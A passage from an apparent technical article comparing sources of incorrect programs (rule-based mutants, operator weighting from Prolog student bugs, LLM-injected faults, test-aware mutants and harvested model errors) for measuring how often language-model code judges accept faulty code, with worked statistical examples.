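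Gu and colleagues also found that counterfeits confused other models as much as the model that wrote them, and that counterfeits from strong and weak models were equally hard to judge. This matters for Mahmud's comparison because its model errors came from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family well behind current models. If the finding still holds, errors from newer models may be no harder to judge, even if they are less frequent.

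### Mutants as controlled tests

The main argument for mutants is still that they change one thing at a time. A judge may accept a failed attempt for many reasons. But if it accepts both the reference program and a mutant of it, and its answers don't vary much from run to run, it has failed to act on one known change.

Bundt and colleagues found injected bugs much easier to detect than real ones, but they argue on similar grounds that injected bugs are still useful for learning where each tool is strong or weak. For example, AFL's jump from 15 bugs to 655 shows exactly what the list of constants contributed, because the experimenters knew what triggered each bug. The jump is a poor guide to how many real bugs AFL would find.

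The same approach can help to explain a judge's mistakes on model errors. If a judge accepts the failed attempt at HumanEval task 121, the experimenter can show it M1, which behaves identically. If the judge rejects M1, it probably interprets the required positions correctly but may have trouble following the loop. If it accepts M1 as well, it may have misinterpreted the requirement or failed to account for Python counting positions from zero. A version of the task that states the counting rule would help to distinguish these two explanations. The experimenter can also change the loop's starting point from 1 to 0, which makes the attempt correct, and check whether the judge's score rises.

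## When to use other sources of incorrect programs

Rule-based mutants take little effort to make and show exactly what a judge missed, but the judges in Mahmud's hardware comparison caught them more easily than model errors. An experimenter who wants more realistic faults can choose edits that match observed mistakes, have a language model write the faults, or collect programs that a model got wrong without being asked to. These alternatives usually give the experimenter less control over the fault, and sometimes less confidence in the label.

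### Operators weighted by observed mistakes

The smallest change is to keep the mutation rules but copy the mix of mistakes that programmers make. Brancas, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?*, did this for Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical rules. They took 7,201 submissions from 265 students on a nine-week course and kept the 767 that passed more tests than the student's previous version and changed only one predicate (roughly, a function). They classified 200 of these by hand.

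In 59 of the 200, the only problem was a missing predicate. The researchers left these out because the students had probably been testing unfinished work. They used the other 141 programs to weight each mutation operator by how often the mistake occurred in programs where it was possible. For example, three programs lacked a negation and 31 used negation, so the weight is 3/31, or 9.7%. The tool picks an edit according to these weights and runs the tests. If the mutant passes them all or fails to load, the tool picks again.

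In a set of 16,000 mutants, most kinds of mistake had a share within two percentage points of their share among the students' bugs, largely because the weights came from the same students. Mistakes with the "cut", a command that stops Prolog from looking for further solutions, were an exception. They made up 6.9% of the students' bugs but only 1.3% of the mutants, because the tests often failed to detect a missing or extra cut and the tool discarded those mutants. So keeping only killed mutants can undo part of the weighting. An experimenter can avoid this by deciding in advance how many killed mutants each operator should contribute.

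Most deletions and replacements looked like real student errors, but some insertions didn't. Insertions need new code, which the tool generated with a program synthesizer that produces anything with a valid structure. One inserted condition was `[] < V0`, which tests whether an empty list is less than a variable that has no value. A judge could reject that program without reading the task. Brancas and colleagues suggest using a language model trained on student code for such insertions.

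The same method would work with a few hundred failed attempts by a language model in place of the student programs. It may not require new mutants, because an experimenter who already has a judge's false acceptance rate for each operator can put the observed shares into the formula for $R$ given earlier. But weighting can't add faults that the operators can't make. In 13 of the student programs, at least one predicate was so wrong that it needed rewriting from scratch. Such programs were probably more common among the submissions that the researchers excluded for changing several predicates.

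### Edits learned from code and from real bugs

A model can make edits that nobody has written a rule for. For example, μBERT hides part of a program and has a small code model fill the gap, while LEAM learned from real bugs where and how to change code. Ibrahimzada and colleagues compared these two earlier tools with their own, BugFarm, which creates faults that target a particular model.

When a language model processes a program, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each word or symbol contributes to the model's representation of the code. BugFarm finds the 10% of statements with the least attention, prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo to insert a bug there, and keeps the result only if the changed statements still get little attention. Of the BugFarm mutants that compiled, 85.5% were confirmed bugs, compared with about 60% for the two older tools. Each mutant cost about $0.0004.

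A bug detector trained on LEAM's bugs missed 58.5% of BugFarm's bugs and 41.7% of μBERT's. The differences were smaller for detectors trained on real bugs. One missed 68.1% of BugFarm's bugs and 63.8% of μBERT's, and another missed about 39% of each. These two detectors were right only about half the time on a mix of buggy and correct code, so their results are weak evidence of how a competent judge would perform.

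BugFarm also needs access to the target model's internals, so it can't be used on most commercial judges. Because it fits the faults to one model, its results aren't a fair basis for ranking that model against others. It is better suited to looking for the kinds of faults that one judge misses.

Wang and colleagues tried to imitate real bugs instead. Their system searches 130,000 real bugs for one whose corrected code resembles the code to be mutated, then gives a language model that bug and its fix as an example. The earlier mutant that swapped `getRowCount` for `getColumnCount` came from a retrieved bug that had also confused rows with columns.

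To measure how closely a mutant resembles a real bug, they compared the tests that each fails. If $F_m$ is the set of tests that the mutant fails and $F_b$ the set that the real bug fails, the similarity is

$$O = \frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m|\,|F_b|}}$$

On 1,991 real Java bugs, the average was 38.4%, compared with 25.6% for an earlier method that used the same examples in every prompt.

The measure compares only behaviour. On the three examples for HumanEval task 121, the language model's failed attempt has a similarity of 1 to mutant M1 and $1/\sqrt{3}$ (about 0.58) to M3. A judge may still treat M1 and the attempt differently, because it reads their text.

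### Faults that a model injects on request

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it a correct program and ask it to add a fault. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI each add one fault per program, from five categories such as conditions and loops. This produced 8,808 programs in C++, Java and Python.

The researchers checked only that the programs had valid syntax or compiled, so some injected faults may not change the output. This matters most for the 2,722 programs made from corrected code, because the other 6,086 already contained a human bug and are incorrect unless the model happened to repair it. An experimenter can run the tests included in the collection on the 2,722 and drop any program that passes.

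An injected fault also differs from an ordinary model error, because the model is given a correct program and decides how to break it, rather than trying to write a correct program and failing. Granger and colleagues acknowledge that naturally occurring faults would be more realistic, but say that collecting them at scale is infeasible, partly because records rarely show which code a model wrote. That is an obstacle in company software, but not on benchmark tasks, where the experimenter can ask models for solutions.

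*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful procedure on real software projects, each with a known bug and its fix. Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that could explore the project, altered the corrected code using one of five strategies based on errors that models commonly make. It could edit only the files that the real fix had changed. Each mutant had to compile and fail at least one test that the fix had made pass. A model then wrote ten test suites for each task, and the researchers selected from the mutants that went undetected by more than three of them.

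The final set has 2,636 mutants in ten languages. Test suites written by language models detected 39.8% of them on average, compared with 71.0% of conventional mutants. Part of this difference comes from the last step, which removes mutants that model-written tests catch easily. A similar step would be risky in a test of judges, because a judge would look worse than it is if the experimenter kept only the faults it had missed.

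Sun and colleagues also checked whether using Claude to make the mutants had favoured any of the models under test, by repeating the experiment with mutants from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder. Detection rates changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed almost the same, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.93. However, the models under test were writing tests. A judge reads the mutant's code, so it may be more sensitive to the style of the model that wrote it. Making one set of faults with each of two unrelated models would show whether the judges' ranking stays the same.

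### Mutants that pass the basic tests

Kiele and colleagues also required language models to write small, realistic faults that the benchmark's original tests would miss. The prompt contained the task, the reference program and those tests. The model first looked for valid inputs that the tests didn't cover, then planned an edit and traced each test by hand to check that the mutant would pass. A mutant counted as a success if it passed the original tests and failed the extended ones, which the model hadn't been given.

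The table gives the success rates for mutmut and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | mutmut | Gemini, original tests not shown | Gemini, original tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 4.4% (126 of 2,841) | 12.2% (20 of 164) | 87.8% (144 of 164) |
| MBPP | 5.7% (195 of 3,427) | 23.0% (87 of 378) | 79.1% (299 of 378) |

Seeing the tests accounted for most of the difference. Weaker models gained less in absolute terms. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, rose from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval.

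The raw counts are much closer than the percentages. mutmut made 126 successful HumanEval mutants and Gemini made 144. But Gemini wrote one per task, so its mutants cover 144 tasks, while many of mutmut's may come from the same few programs. Gemini's successful mutants typically failed between 10% and 30% of the extended tests, and Kiele and colleagues found no clear difference from mutmut's, so Gemini's faults weren't clearly subtler.

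The time needed to make each usable incorrect program depends on which mutants the experimenter can use. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 36.6 seconds per successful HumanEval mutant, while mutmut took 54.0. That comparison excludes the 1,473 mutmut mutants that ran and failed the original tests. Such mutants can't reveal gaps in those tests, but they can still be used as incorrect programs for testing a judge. If they are counted, mutmut took about 4.3 seconds per incorrect program and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini about 34.5.

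Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants passed even the extended tests. One of the researchers examined them by hand and found 49 real faults, 9 equivalent mutants and 7 whose status depended on how one read the task. When a model has looked for gaps in the tests, most survivors may be incorrect, so checking them by hand is more worthwhile than usual. Some of the 49 are still debatable. One is for a task that asks how often one string occurs in another. No test tries an empty string, and it isn't clear that the task was meant to cover that case.

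Like the more deceptive model errors, these mutants pass weak tests. But they are still edits of a reference program that the judge may have memorised. The experiment didn't include any judges, so it is unknown whether judges find these mutants harder than ordinary ones.

### Using rules and a model together

Rule-based and model-made mutants can be used together. To test postconditions (checks on a function's result), Zhang and Zhai added model-made mutants to those from mutmut's and PIT's operators. For the model-made mutants, a tool found each condition, loop header and function call, replaced the line with a placeholder, and prompted GPT-4o mini for a faulty line to put there.

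A set of postconditions counted as complete if it held for the original function and caught every mutant. The table shows how often two models wrote complete sets for each choice of mutants.

| Mutants included | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25.5% | 20.7% |
| Rule-based only | 30.9% | 29.4% |
| Model-made only | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| A random 20% of all mutants | 30.7% | 26.1% |

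Catching every mutant is easier when there are fewer of them, so a higher score after removing one family doesn't by itself show that the family had different faults. Removing the model-made mutants raised GPT-5's score about as much as removing 80% of all mutants at random (last row), and raised Claude's by more, so the model-made mutants seem to include faults that the rules didn't produce. For Llama 4, removing the rule-based mutants had the larger effect, raising its score from 9.4% to 12.8%.

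A postcondition runs alongside the program, so these results may not carry over to a judge that only reads it. They are still a reason to include both families when testing a judge and to report a separate false acceptance rate for each.

### Collecting the errors that models make

Collecting model errors takes little more than asking models to solve tasks and running the tests. Zhao and colleagues kept 457 problems, with 16 attempts at each, or 7,312 programs in all. They then randomly selected one program per verdict for each problem, which left 1,860.

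Keeping only one program of each kind per problem changes what the results mean. Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts at a problem give wrong answers, one runs out of time and three are correct. The benchmark then contains one wrong answer, one timeout and one correct program. This ensures enough examples of the rarer failures, but a judge's false acceptance rate on the benchmark isn't its rate on the programs the models wrote. To estimate that rate, an experimenter should keep all the failed attempts or draw from them at random.

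The set is also old, and its errors come from models that few people still use. CodeJudgeBench has more recent problems, but it is better still to collect errors from the model whose code the judge will review. The main difficulty is that strong models fail less often. If a model solves 95% of the available tasks, collecting 200 errors takes about 4,000 tasks, and all the errors come from tasks that are hard for that model.

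The experimenter also doesn't know what is wrong with a harvested program until somebody repairs it. It may have several faults, or use an algorithm that can't work. A judge from the same family as the model that wrote the program may also misread the task in the same way, although Gu and colleagues found that deceptive errors confused other models about as much as the model that wrote them.

### Choosing a source for each purpose

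| Source | Label | Control over the fault | Realism | Cost | Bias towards a generating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based mutants | firm once a test fails | exact | limited | very low | none |
| Operators weighted by observed mistakes | firm once a test fails | exact | more realistic mix, same small edits | somebody has to classify real errors | none |
| Faults that a model injects | firm only if tests confirm them | partial | varies with the prompt and examples | one or more model calls per fault | possible |
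| Test-aware mutants | firm, but requires a second, stronger test suite | partial | pass basic tests, as deceptive errors do | model calls and extra tests | possible |
| Harvested model errors | as good as the tests | none | highest, for the same model and similar tasks | low per attempt, higher if failures are rare | reflects the models that wrote them |

Suppose a company uses a judge to check Python functions written by one language model.

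To find out which types of fault the judge misses, the company should start with rule-based mutants, because it needs to know what changed in each program. For each common operator, it could take 100 killed mutants, each from a different task. If the judge accepts 10 of the 100, its false acceptance rate for that operator is 10%, give or take about 6 points. This is precise enough to distinguish an operator that the judge handles well from one whose mutants it accepts a third of the time. Model-injected faults can cover types that no operator makes, such as a misread requirement, as long as a test confirms each one.

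To estimate how many faulty programs the judge will accept in use, the company needs incorrect programs written by a model. It could have its code-writing model attempt 1,000 tasks that resemble its own and have thorough tests. If 200 attempts fail and the judge accepts 24 of them, the false acceptance rate is 12%, give or take about 4.5 points. If programs normally have to pass a few basic tests before reaching the judge, the company should apply those tests first and calculate the rate on the remaining failures. Test-aware mutants wouldn't give this rate, because their faults don't occur with the same frequencies as the model's own errors.

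A fixed set of mutants works best for checking a judge after each update, for example one mutant from each of 500 tasks, along with the task's reference program. The company can then compare the old and new judges on the same programs. Suppose the new judge misses 18 mutants that the old one caught, and catches 8 that the old one missed. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the company should repeat the test on other mutants before rejecting the update. It can use the reference programs to check whether false rejections have risen.

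If the judge already catches nearly every mutant, the set can't show an improvement. Adding test-aware mutants may help. Adding the mutants the current judge missed would be a mistake, because a judge whose answers vary between runs would catch some of them on a second attempt without having improved.

### Checking mutant results with a few model errors

A small set of model errors can show whether a result on mutants is too optimistic. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of the mutants, and the company collects 60 model errors from 60 different tasks. At the same rate, the judge would accept about one of them. If it accepts six, the 2% figure is almost certainly too low for model errors, since a 2% rate would produce six or more acceptances in only about one in 800 such samples. The new estimate of the acceptance rate is 10%, but with so few programs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4%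 to 20%.

Agreement between the two error rates is harder to establish. If the judge rejects all 60 programs, its true rate of accepting incorrect programs could still be as high as 5%, so the result is compatible with the 2% from the mutants but doesn't confirm it.

The errors that the judge accepts are also worth reading. If four of the six involve a missing special case, the company can check how the judge did on mutants with a deleted condition. A high false acceptance rate there would mean that the weakness was visible in the mutant results but not in the overall average, and reweighting the operators would make the estimate more accurate. If the judge caught nearly all of those mutants, reweighting won't help, and the company needs more model errors of that kind.
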